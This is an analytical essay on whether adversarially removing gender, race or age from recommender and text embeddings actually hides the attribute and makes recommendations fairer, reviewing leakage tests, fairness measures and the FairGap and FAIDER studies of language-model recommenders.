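Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave the first clear demonstration that a removed attribute can still be recovered. They trained a small recurrent network to turn each tweet into a vector and predict from it whether the tweet was positive or negative. Gradient reversal was meant to remove information about the tweeter's race from the vector. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so they largely reflected dialect. The data contained equal numbers from each group, so guessing race at random would be right 50% of the time.

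After 50 passes through the data, the discriminator was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained an attacker with the same design on the same tweets. The attacker was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on 166,000 new tweets. They repeated the test with other attributes and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and the discriminator ended near 50% every time.

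| Task and attribute | Attacker without removal | Attacker after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, the attacker kept more than four fifths of its advantage over chance, although the discriminator's score suggested complete removal.

Stronger discriminators did not always help. Using five discriminators together cut the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Increasing a discriminator's hidden units from 300 to 5,000 reduced leakage of gender but raised leakage of age to 60.2%, higher than without removal.

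Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers could recover the attribute even from the tweets used to train the network, so the leak was not just a failure to generalise. Attackers tested on a held-out tenth of those tweets reached 58% to 64% accuracy. Rare words may be part of the explanation. The tweets that attackers consistently classified contained rarer words than the others, and a rare word's vector receives few updates during training. Films that few people have rated could cause the same difficulty in a recommender.

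### Two attackers, two answers

The same gap appears in recommenders. Ganhör and colleagues tested a range of removal strengths on film and music data, and at every strength a new attacker predicted the protected attribute better than the discriminator did.

A new attacker can also miss what another kind of attacker finds. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023) tested several removal methods with both a small neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the votes of many small decision trees. Each attacker trained on the vectors and genders of 10% of users and classified the rest. These are the AUCs on MovieLens-1M:

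| Removal method | Neural matrix factorisation: network | Neural matrix factorisation: trees | LightGCN: network | LightGCN: trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Discriminator | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pulling each woman towards each man | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Matching the two groups' distributions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

All three methods appeared to work when tested only with the neural network. The tree-based classifiers still showed substantial leakage after removal with a discriminator. After the pairwise method, they identified gender almost perfectly, far better than they did from the untreated embeddings.

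A small example shows how attackers' results can differ this much. Suppose four women have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four men have the same vectors multiplied by three. Both groups average (0, 0). A linear attacker scores each user by a weighted sum of the two numbers. Every user has an opposite of the same gender, so whenever a woman scores above a man, her opposite scores below his. The AUC is therefore exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. A non-linear attacker can add the squares of the two numbers, which gives 1 for every woman and 9 for every man, and so an AUC of 1. A decision tree can also separate the groups by testing whether either number is above 2 or below −2. Cui and colleagues added random Fourier features to their linear probes to detect such patterns.

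The pairwise method may have created such a pattern. It minimises the squared distance between every woman's vector and every man's, plus α times each vector's squared distance from its original position. At the minimum, a woman's vector is a weighted average of the men's mean (weight 2 × the number of men) and her original vector (weight α). The differences among women therefore shrink in proportion to the number of men, and the differences among men in proportion to the number of women. MovieLens-1M has about 2.5 men for every woman, so with a small α the men's vectors end up about 2.5 times as spread out as the women's.

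The trees succeeded on users they had not trained on, so the pattern they found was real, although *Making Users Indistinguishable* attributes their success to overfitting on two very narrow distributions. The neural network labelled nearly everyone as the same gender, which suggests that it failed to learn from such tightly packed vectors.

Matching the distributions defeated both attackers and lowered NDCG@10 with neural matrix factorisation by only 0.4%. That would be an excellent result, but attackers with more than 604 labelled users might recover more of the attribute. The result also may not transfer well to other models, since NDCG@10 fell by about a third when *LEGO* tested a later version of the method on LightGCN.

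LEGO's low leakage needs checking for the same reason. The paper used only a neural network as its attacker, on the grounds that *Making Users Indistinguishable* had found it the strongest. That was mostly true for untreated vectors, but tree-based attackers were stronger in every comparison on vectors treated with a discriminator. LEGO also uses true labels to adjust each user's vector individually, as the pairwise method does, so it should be tested against a tree-based attacker before anyone relies on its balanced accuracy of 0.51. The *Reproducibility Companion Paper* kept both kinds of attacker.

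### A sound test

Together these results suggest the following procedure for a platform that wants to check its own embeddings.

1. Freeze the recommender and export the vectors that an outsider could obtain. If the platform also stores or shares the original vectors, test those too.
2. Divide the users into three groups, one to train the attackers, one to choose their settings and one for the final score. Where possible, keep the last group's attribute labels out of the removal training as well, since removal may work less well for people whose labels it never used.
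3. Rescale each dimension so that small differences remain visible, then train a linear classifier, neural networks of several sizes and boosted trees. Choose the strongest on the second group and report its score on the third.
4. Give each attribute value equal total weight in training, and score with balanced accuracy or AUC.
5. Compare the score with chance by repeating the whole test with shuffled labels, and with the score on untreated embeddings, to confirm that the attackers can find the attribute when it is there.

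An attacker that guesses gender at random can score slightly above or below a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If the test set contains a fifth of MovieLens-1M's users, about 342 women and 866 men, random guessing will score between 0.47 and 0.53 in about 95% of tests. A score of 0.51 is therefore consistent with either complete removal of gender information or slight leakage.

Scores well below 0.5 can also mean that the attribute is recoverable, because an attacker can reverse every guess. *LEGO* treats lower scores as better, but in one of its tests on MovieLens-1M, the attacker's balanced accuracy on gender was 0.475, which would become 0.525 with the guesses reversed. Elazar and Goldberg avoid this mistake by measuring the distance from 50% in either direction.

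An average over several training runs can also hide leakage in individual runs. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, *LEGO* reports an average balanced accuracy of 0.548 for a rival method that uses discriminators, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across ten runs. Some of those runs must have leaked a great deal. A platform should test the specific model it deploys, since that model comes from a single run.

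Few of the published leakage scores come from a test this thorough. Resheff and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier but scored them by plain accuracy. Wu and colleagues, who filter film vectors as well as user vectors, measured gender leakage by AUC but tried only a linear attacker. Even a thorough test shows only that the chosen attackers failed, and anyone who steals the vectors can try newer attackers on them later.

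### Routes around a clean vector

A platform also stores the user's history, which is the most direct way to recover the attribute without the embedding. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) showed that a recommender could infer a private attribute from ratings alone, and could learn it sooner by choosing which films to ask the user to rate.

In *Recommending with an Agenda*, the platform is the attacker, so removing the attribute from user embeddings would not have protected anyone. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that the pioneering study of attribute inference predicted gender with 80% accuracy, and argues that stereotyped tastes make gender easier to infer.

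To infer gender from a person's history, an outsider would need that history, or enough of it from public reviews, and examples from people whose gender is known. Removing the attribute from the embedding doesn't prevent this. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) states that it aims to protect the trained model, not the information in the original interaction data. The platform usually can't delete the history, because it needs it for retraining and, if it uses a variational autoencoder, for computing the user's vector.

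Someone who has the item vectors and knows which items a person chose can similarly try to infer the attribute from those vectors. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the item vectors predicted gender almost as well as the user's own vector did before filtering. Inferring gender from other people who rated the same films worked less well. It also requires many users' records, so mainly insiders or someone who has stolen the database could do it.

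Leaving the names off item vectors may not stop an outsider from identifying the items. Beková and Alves tested this with vectors that language models compute from film descriptions, assuming the outsider can run the same model on public information about films. They ranked 5,000 candidate titles by similarity to each unnamed vector and scored the result by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right film always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. Across six language models, the score was 0.91 to 0.99 when the platform's text included the title and 0.69 to 0.88 when it contained only the plot.

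Rewriting the plots to hide names reduced the score to at most 0.09 against an outsider who had titles, but only to 0.32–0.37 against one who had descriptions. It also made rating predictions worse. In another test, a few known ratings were often enough to pick out a user's record in the rating data. Beková and Alves did not try to infer gender, and their method depends on text, so it does not apply directly to item vectors learned from clicks. But it can turn unnamed items back into a readable history, from which somebody could infer gender.

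Inferring attributes from the recommendation list requires the least access, since an outsider may only need to see a shared list or a screen. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, trained a classifier on lists of fifty recommendations and found a weak signal of users' attributes, even when the recommender had never received those attributes. However, they scored the classifier by averaging the F1 scores of the groups and compared it with always guessing the largest group, which is an easy baseline to beat on that measure. With MovieLens-1M's proportions of men and women, the baseline scores 0.42, while tossing a coin scores 0.48.

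Zhang and Liu also found little gender information in the lists alone. Their best classifier identified gender correctly for 71.0% of MovieLens-1M users, slightly fewer than always guessing "male" would. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they added information from film titles, and reached 76.4% only with the viewing records of most other users. Plain accuracy may understate the leakage, as it did for Ganhör and colleagues.

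Both studies used recommenders from which the attribute had not been removed. Removing it from the user vector should make it harder to recover from the recommendation lists, since the recommender computes them from that vector. But many recommenders also leave out items the user has already chosen, so the lists still contain a little information about the user's history.

### The value of partial removal

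Defenders of removal can argue that an imperfect method is still useful. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) defines removal as complete when attackers can no longer distinguish the attribute, and adds that protecting privacy is pointless if the recommender no longer serves its users. How well this argument holds depends on what the removal is for.

Partial removal helps privacy by making guesses less reliable. Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 71% of the women and 71% of the men in MovieLens-1M, about as well as the attacker in Ganhör and colleagues' experiment did before removal. About 49% of the users it labels as women are women. If removal lowers both rates to 57%, that share falls to 34%, not far above the 28% of all users who are women. Advertisers or thieves who want to sort a whole population by gender would then gain much less.

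Some people can remain exposed even when attackers' average accuracy is low, so a low average offers little reassurance to someone whom disclosure could endanger. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times, training an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and their shared prediction was correct for 776 of them (82%), although the attackers' usual accuracy was below 60%.

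For fairness, the benefit is roughly proportional. If the best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of B, and the recommendations depend on the user only through the vector, then for any item

|P(shown | woman) − P(shown | man)| ≤ 2B − 1.

Lowering B from 0.71 to 0.57 reduces the largest possible difference from 42 to 14 percentage points. The guarantee holds only if B is measured with the best possible attacker, so a platform that tests only a weak one will calculate a limit that is too low.

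Whether lower leakage is enough for legal compliance depends on the rule. It could support a claim to have taken reasonable precautions, but it would not show that a lender had made no use of gender where the law forbids it, or fulfil a promise to ignore a user's gender entirely. *LEGO* cites the right to be forgotten as a reason for removal, but it measures success by an attacker's score and does not say what score the law would accept.

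## Does hiding the attribute make recommendations fairer?

Suppose a recommender knows nothing about a user except an embedding e, and e is statistically independent of gender. For any list L,

P(L | woman) = Σ P(L | e) × P(e | woman) = Σ P(L | e) × P(e | man) = P(L | man),

where the sums run over all possible embeddings. The middle step holds because independence makes every embedding equally common among women and men. The two groups therefore receive each list equally often, which is demographic parity. Vassøy and Langseth reach the same conclusion in their survey: neutral embeddings should lead to neutral recommendations.

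The derivation holds whether or not users like their recommendations. Vassøy and Langseth treat equal recommendations and equally useful recommendations as separate aims, and warn that some aims in this field conflict.

### Seventy men and thirty women

Suppose a site has 70 men and 30 women and can show each person one of two films, X or Y. Each person likes exactly one of them. 80% of the men and 30% of the women like X, and the rest like Y.

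If gender is the only information the site has about people, it does best by showing X to the men and Y to the women. This satisfies 80% of the men and 70% of the women, 77 people in all. If the site may not use gender and has no other information, it has to treat everyone alike, and X is the better choice because 65 people like it and only 35 like Y. The men still see X, so 80% of them are satisfied, but only 30% of the women are. The gap in satisfaction has grown from 10 percentage points to 50, even though everyone now gets the same recommendation. The change helps the nine women who like X and harms the 21 who like Y.

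A real recommender also knows people's histories. The last three rows of the table cover the other extreme, a hypothetical site that knows exactly which film each person likes.

| What the site does | Men satisfied | Women satisfied | People satisfied | Gap in how often men and women see X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows X to men and Y to women | 80% | 70% | 77 | 100 points |
| Shows X to everyone | 80% | 30% | 65 | 0 |
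| Tosses a coin for each person | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Shows everyone the film they like | 100% | 100% | 100 | 50 points |
| Shows X to 80% of each group | 100% | 50% | 85 | 0 |
| Shows X to 55% of each group | 75% | 75% | 75 | 0 |

Suppose a site shows one of two films to each of 70 men and 30 women, and 80% of the men but only 30% of the women prefer film X. Demographic parity requires the site to show X to the same share of each group, so some people get the wrong film even if the site knows everyone's preference. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 50%. The site satisfies the most people by showing X to 80% of each group, which puts the whole loss on the women, the smaller group. Compared with showing X to 30% of each group, this satisfies 35 more men and 15 fewer women. With 70 women and 30 men, showing X to 30% would satisfy the most people,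 and the whole loss would fall on the men. Showing X to 55% of each group would spread the loss evenly, but training a recommender to minimise its average error does not favour that option.

Some fairness measures fail to detect the problem. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, a 2021 paper on text classification, compares true positive rates between groups. For film recommendations, this rate is the share, among people who like a film, who are shown it. If the site shows everyone film X and nobody film Y, the rate for X is 100% among both men and women, and the rate for Y is 0% among both. Both films pass, although the site serves women much worse overall because far fewer of them like X.

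In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021), Do and colleagues propose envy-freeness, which means that no user would be better off with another user's recommendations. Identical lists always meet this condition. Do and colleagues also object to requiring equal satisfaction, because in general this is possible only by making the best-served users worse off without benefiting anyone. In the first row of the table, the site could close the gap by showing Y to a randomly chosen sixth of the men, but that would bring men down to 70% without helping any women.

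### Job adverts and films

Yao and Huang argue in *Beyond Parity* (2017) that demographic parity is appropriate only when people's preferences are unrelated to the protected attribute. Gender, race and age influence what people like, so enforcing parity can make recommendations much worse. Yao and Huang therefore compare prediction errors between groups.

Suppose men give a film four stars on average and women give it three. With 70 men and 30 women, the best single prediction is 3.7 stars. This prediction satisfies parity, but it is 0.3 stars too low for the average man and 0.7 too high for the average woman. One of Yao and Huang's measures, value unfairness, is the difference between these signed errors, which here is a full star. Predicting four stars for men and three for women would eliminate value unfairness but violate parity by a full star. COFFEE's constraint on explanations similarly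 lets the text differ as long as its quality does not.

This argument is persuasive for films, where the main harm is a wasted evening. It is weaker for jobs, because past choices are a poor guide to what people should see. Suppose X is an engineering post and Y is a lower-paid office job. Perhaps only 30% of women clicked on posts like X because the site seldom showed them any, or because they expected employers to reject them. A recommender that accurately predicts those clicks will keep women away from the better-paid work. Vassøy and Langseth consider it more harmful to consistently recommend low-income careers to women than to perpetuate differences in film taste. If the aim is to give women and men the same opportunities, a fall in measured accuracy may be part of correcting this pattern.

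*Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) tested removing gender from the embeddings used for job recommendations. It found that a classifier could predict gender from the embeddings of anonymised CVs with an AUC of 0.94, and that recommendations based on these embeddings could perpetuate the wage gap. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones before training changed little. Training against a discriminator reduced the AUC to 0.82 and barely affected how accurately the embeddings predicted a person's industry.

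The paper concludes that the improvement was more than superficial. But an AUC of 0.82 is slightly higher than the 0.80 that Hua and colleagues measured on untreated matrix factorisation embeddings of film viewers. Embeddings that reveal this much about gender do not guarantee that women and men will see similar jobs. According to the paper, fully neutral embeddings would probably bring the groups closer to parity but predict industries less well.

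Showing everyone the same list is not enough to make job recommendations fair either. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of a job site whose recommendations are worse for women. A site that showed every user the same ten engineering jobs would satisfy parity but be useless to nurses. A better aim is for women and men with the same qualifications to see the same jobs. This resembles the conditional independence that Funke and colleagues proposed, and it requires an embedding that keeps information about qualifications even where they correlate with gender.

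*Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (2020) offers a compromise by correcting gender bias in recommendations of sensitive items, such as careers and college majors. It reports little loss of performance on data from MovieLens and Facebook. A platform that sells films and advertises jobs could apply a strict rule to the jobs and let film recommendations differ by gender.

Scarcity is another reason to treat the two cases differently. In *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (2022), Ekstrand and Pera point out that users in most domains do not compete for good recommendations, so a woman who gets a better film suggestion takes nothing from anyone else. They regard unequal accuracy as a sign that the system is failing some users, and they warn that training a recommender to minimise the difference can put users in competition with each other. An employer, by contrast,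 usually fills a post once, so people who see the advert gain an advantage over those who don't.

A platform can pursue equal service without hiding the attribute. *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) alters the network of users and items, choosing the changes that leave the smallest difference in NDCG between groups. It achieved smaller differences than the methods it was compared with, and in several settings its recommenders were among the most accurate. In their replication, Boratto and colleagues tested for both equal service, which they called "equity", and parity, which they called "independence".

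Most of the evidence comes from movie recommendation, the domain where parity is hardest to justify. Of the 47 studies that Vassøy and Langseth reviewed, 27 used MovieLens and one used a recruitment dataset. The reviewers attribute the shortage of sensitive datasets largely to privacy concerns.

### Leakage scores reported as fairness

Many researchers test for fairness without looking at the recommendations. Cui and colleagues aim for counterfactual fairness but consider it infeasible to test every counterfactual prompt. They measure how far an attacker's AUC for predicting the attribute is from 0.5, averaged over the attribute's values, and do not compare recommendation lists. They call this measure the Counterfactual Leakage Gap and interpret zero as perfect counterfactual fairness.

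Ganhör and colleagues measure bias by how well an attacker can predict the protected attribute from the user embedding, and they describe a model as bias-free when the attacker's balanced accuracy is 0.5. Vassøy and Langseth note that, by design, leakage measures do not include the recommender's output, and that some studies report only leakage measures.

Zero leakage does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose that on one site, half the women and half the men like slow films. The recommender shows a thriller to the women who like slow films and to the men who don't. Let the embedding be a single number, 1 for users who get the thriller and 0 for everyone else. Half of each gender has a 1, so the best possible attacker gets an AUC of 0.5. But changing any user's gender while keeping their taste in films the same would reverse the recommendation.

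Both Li, Chen and colleagues and Hua and colleagues treat independence as enough for counterfactual fairness. The example shows that they must also assume that a user's embedding would have been the same if the user's gender had been different. An attacker cannot check this assumption, because its data include only one gender for each user. Vassøy and Langseth also observe that removing an attribute on the basis of correlations is closer to demographic parity than to counterfactual fairness.

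Low leakage is better evidence for demographic parity, provided that the recommender has no other source of information about gender, such as film titles in a language model's prompt. The leakage must also be low for the strongest possible attacker, because *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that more powerful models may recover the attribute.

Finally, the users must resemble those on whom the platform measured leakage. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity without access to the population where it will be used. Suppose an embedding records only whether a user likes slow films, and half of the women and half of the men do. The embedding then reveals nothing about gender. If the site opens in a country where 70% of women and 40% of men like slow films, an attacker can infer gender from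 the same embedding with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A slow film recommended to everyone who likes such films will also reach a larger share of women than men. A platform therefore needs to repeat its tests when its users change.

### FairGap: change inside the model and change in the list

Lu and colleagues changed only the stated gender, age or race in prompts to six open-weight models and recorded what happened inside the models. Their August 2026 benchmark, FairGap, covers films, books and video games.

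The output change is 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two top-ten lists, a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top. The formula as printed would give 0.35 even for two identical lists, but some of the published averages are as low as 0.07, so the score must have been rescaled. The internal change is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's hidden vectors for the two prompts. It was measured at four depths, with more weight given to those where a linear classifier could identify the attribute more easily.

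If these internal differences caused the lists to change, users with a large internal change should also have a large output change. Lu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two. Averaged over the six models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.04 for race on video games to 0.22 for race on films. For individual combinations of model, dataset and attribute, the highest correlation was 0.38 and several were negative.

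The correlation also depends on which tokens the hidden vectors come from. For gender and films in Llama 8B, it was 0.06 at the last token of the prompt, the position used in the main results. It was 0.18 with vectors averaged over the whole prompt and −0.24 with vectors from only the words that stated the gender. All three correlations are fairly weak, and the last has the opposite sign from the other two.

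Lu and colleagues then tried to suppress gender inside the models. They computed the average difference between the hidden vectors for "woman" and "man" prompts, and removed that direction from the five layers where it best separated the prompts. They removed it only while the model was reading the prompt.

| Model and data | Internal change, before → after | Output change, before → after |
|---|---|---|
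| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

Suppressing gender made the lists for "woman" and "man" less alike in all three tests, most of all in Qwen3-32B.

The paper summarises the intervention in six rows, but it measured the effect of suppression in only three. The other three, which include every row on age or race, are estimates that assume the 7.8-fold internal reduction measured in Qwen3-32B. The measured evidence therefore covers only gender, in two Qwen models. The paper also recommends rewriting the prompt as a gentler remedy. In all three rows marked as measured, the output change after rewriting is exactly 5% lower. The paper assumes the same reduction for its estimated rows, so this advice needs better evidence.

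These results don't contradict the argument that independent embeddings produce independent lists, because deleting one direction in five layers leaves gender in the rest of the network, and the prompt still contains the word "woman" or "man". Later layers can also easily distinguish two vectors separated by a small cosine distance. Because the model writes its list one title at a time, a slight difference that changes the first title can alter all the others. The deletion may also have damaged the model in ways unrelated to gender. Deleting an unrelated direction of similar importance would test this, but Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

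FairGap states the protected attribute in the prompt, whereas in most removal experiments the recommender infers it from users' behaviour and encodes it in their embeddings. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about recommenders based on matrix factorisation or a variational autoencoder.

### FAIDER: correcting the list itself

A company that cares about the list of recommended items can control it directly. *FAIDER*, from November 2026, does this for a language model whose weights it cannot change. It needs only the candidate items and the probability the model gives each one.

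Before use, FAIDER collects examples of users and their chosen items. When it builds a list for a woman, it finds men in this collection with very similar histories. It then turns the items into text embeddings and measures the largest distance between the woman's list and the items those men chose. A high quantile of the distances in the collection becomes a fixed threshold. The hard version rejects any item that takes the list over the threshold, and returns nothing if no items remain. The soft version chooses the item with the highest value of

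log(probability) − λ × distance,

where λ is the weight on staying close to the other group.

Suppose the model gives one film a probability of 0.30 and another 0.20, and the list's distance would be 0.9 with the first film and 0.4 with the second. With λ = 0, the system picks the first film. With λ = 1, the scores are −2.10 and −2.01, so it picks the second. After each finished list, λ rises by 0.0475 if the list exceeded the threshold and otherwise falls by 0.0025, though never below zero. One violation therefore raises λ by as much as 19 compliant lists can lower it, which steers the system towards a violation rate of 5%. The paper proves that the rate will not stay above this target in the long run, provided that a large enough λ always produces a compliant list. This condition can fail when all the available candidates are unsuitable.

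The experiments also include UP5, which tries to hide the attribute inside the model, so they allow a rough comparison between hiding gender and correcting the output. Each cell gives NDCG@10, then the average distance between the lists a user gets when only the stated gender changes.

| Data and model | Untreated | UP5 | Soft FAIDER | Hard FAIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, Qwen3-8B | 0.458 / 0.742 | 0.427 / 0.613 | 0.446 / 0.474 | 0.432 / 0.389 |
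| MovieLens, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.402 / 0.701 | 0.374 / 0.556 | 0.397 / 0.243 | 0.371 / 0.398 |
| Amazon films, Qwen3-8B | 0.351 / 0.814 | 0.328 / 0.721 | 0.347 / 0.491 | 0.326 / 0.574 |
| Amazon films, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 / 0.768 | 0.289 / 0.672 | 0.306 / 0.411 | 0.283 / 0.509 |

UP5, which hides the attribute, reduced the distance by 11% to 21% and lowered NDCG@10 by about 7%. Soft FAIDER, which corrects the output, reduced the distance by 36% to 65% and lowered NDCG@10 by no more than 3%. Hiding the attribute made the lists more stable here, unlike in the FairGap tests, but correcting the output stabilized them more and lost less accuracy.

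The comparison favours FAIDER in one respect, because its decoder controls a distance similar to the one used for scoring, while UP5 trains against a discriminator. The experiments also gave FAIDER a ready-made set of candidates, whereas in the full method the language model generates them. FAIDER may do worse when the generated candidates are already stereotyped.

*FAIDER* states that similar lists do not imply equal benefit, and that editing an attribute in a prompt is not a causal counterfactual. In the example of the 70 men and 30 women, a method that only made the lists more alike would move the site towards showing everyone the same film.

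### Which group gains and which loses

None of these experiments with Adv-MultVAE, projection, FairGap or FAIDER reports whether men or women got better recommendations. Ganhör and colleagues give accuracy only for all users together. They also duplicated randomly chosen women's histories in the training data until the two genders were equally represented. This could improve recommendations for women whether or not the model hides gender, so separate results for men and women would have been especially useful.

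Escobedo and colleagues aim to improve fairness across demographic groups with AdvXMultVAE, the version that removes gender and age together, and they mention unequal recommendation quality as one of the harms. They report overall accuracy and attackers' scores, but no accuracy figures for men, women or any age group.

Accuracy could have changed very differently for women and men without affecting the overall figures. On MovieLens-1M, where 28% of users are women, removing both attributes lowered average NDCG@10 by 0.015 at the settings that hid gender best. The average would have dropped by the same amount if women's NDCG@10 fell by 0.053 and men's didn't change, or if men's fell by 0.021 and women's didn't change. It would also have dropped by that amount if women's rose and men's fell by more than 0.021.

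Their experiment also shows that hiding one attribute does little to hide another. When they removed only age, an attacker could still identify gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, almost the same as before. Removing both is more thorough, but separate discriminators for gender and age can miss combinations. Suppose a site has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and recommends a film only to the young women and older men. Half of each gender and half of each age group see it, so neither discriminator can do better than chance, even though every young woman sees the film and no older woman does. A discriminator would have to predict gender and age jointly to detect this.

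FairGap comes closer to measuring how well each group is served. Lu and colleagues scored how well each recommendation list matched the genres in the user's history, then compared the scores for the two stated identities. On MovieLens, switching the stated gender changed this score by an average of 0.03 in Llama 8B and 0.24 in Gemma 7B. But they averaged absolute differences, so a model that favoured women in half the cases and men in the other half would get the same result as one that always favoured men.

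The only reported evidence on which group loses accuracy comes from work that equalises accuracy without necessarily hiding the attribute. Ekstrand and Pera note that training to minimise differences in usefulness between groups has sometimes caused a significant loss for the majority group. The film example illustrates the opposite risk, since demographic parity cut the women's satisfaction from 70% to 30% and left the men's unchanged.
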